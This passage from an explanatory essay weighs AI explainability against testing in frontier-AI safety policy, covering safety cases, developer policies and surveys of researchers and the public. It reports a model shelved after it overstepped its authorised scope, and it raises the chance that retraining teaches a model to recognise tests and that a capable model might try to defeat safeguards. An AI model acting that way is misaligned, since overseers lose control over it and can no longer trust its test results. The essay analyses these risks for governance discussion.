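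Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic might therefore keep developing a model it cannot show to be safe, and a failure to explain the model is even less likely to stop development.

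The affirmative case is a form of *safety case*, a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. Sceptics of explainability can accept this principle, because the explanation might consist mostly of test results.

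Some safety cases depend more on understanding the model than others, depending on the argument they make. For example, a developer might need to show that a model will not carry out a serious cyberattack. While the model lacks the skill, the developer can show this with tests. Once it has the skill, the developer can argue that safeguards would stop an attack, and check this by having experts try to get past them. But if the model might be better than those experts at defeating the safeguards, the developer must also argue that it would not try.

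That last argument is about what the model is pursuing, so evidence from inside the model would be most valuable there. The policies described here do not require such evidence, but as the capability gap grows, developers may find it harder to make a convincing safety case without it.

GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop a release without such evidence. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October 2026, after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI could see that the model overstepped its limits without knowing why. This supports LeCun's view that testing is what matters.

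Stopping a release is easier to justify than allowing one, because a single serious failure can be enough to hold a model back. If OpenAI retrains GPT-6.1 Astra and it then passes, the company will have to decide whether retraining fixed the problem or taught the model to recognise the tests. An explanation of the original failure would help, because the developers could check whether they had removed its cause.

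### What researchers and the public expect

In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Some were asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the AI correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand. Only about 20% of those who answered thought this more likely than not, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

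The result is dated because the survey took place before models that write out long chains of thought became common, and some researchers might have become more hopeful since. The question also asked about users, but developers with access to a model's internals may learn things that users cannot. Most importantly, the answers are forecasts, so they don't show that faithful explanations are impossible or that anyone should wait for them before releasing a system.

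*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with a total of 2,475 participants. People liked interpretable systems across a wide range of uses, and thought interpretability was more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to trade it off against accuracy, they prioritized accuracy in those same situations.

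These answers are consistent, since a patient may badly want to know why a system recommends an operation and still prefer the system that is more often right. But the answers suggest that polling people only on whether explanations are important would overstate how much they would give up to get them.

People who had more time to think gave a more mixed answer. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members. The jurors chose between three AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the two medical scenarios, including stroke diagnosis, but valued explainability at least as much as accuracy in the two non-medical ones, including screening job applicants.

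Their reasons match the philosophical arguments fairly well. Those who favoured accuracy pointed to the effects of decisions on people and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explainability thought it would help people improve their prospects and make it easier to find and correct bias. A rejected applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right treatment quickly.

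Both studies are several years old, and 36 jurors cannot represent a whole country. More importantly, the researchers told participants how accurate each system was. Overseers of a much more capable system may not know its accuracy, and someone who would give up an explanation for known accuracy might choose differently when the accuracy is unknown.

In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems, and 77% disagreed. The organisers chose the panel, so the figure does not represent AI experts in general. The wording may also have influenced the answers, since anyone who thinks people cannot oversee a system effectively without an explanation would have to disagree. Someone who accepts the same facts but thinks good logs, tests and a way to stop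 the system are enough for effective oversight could agree.
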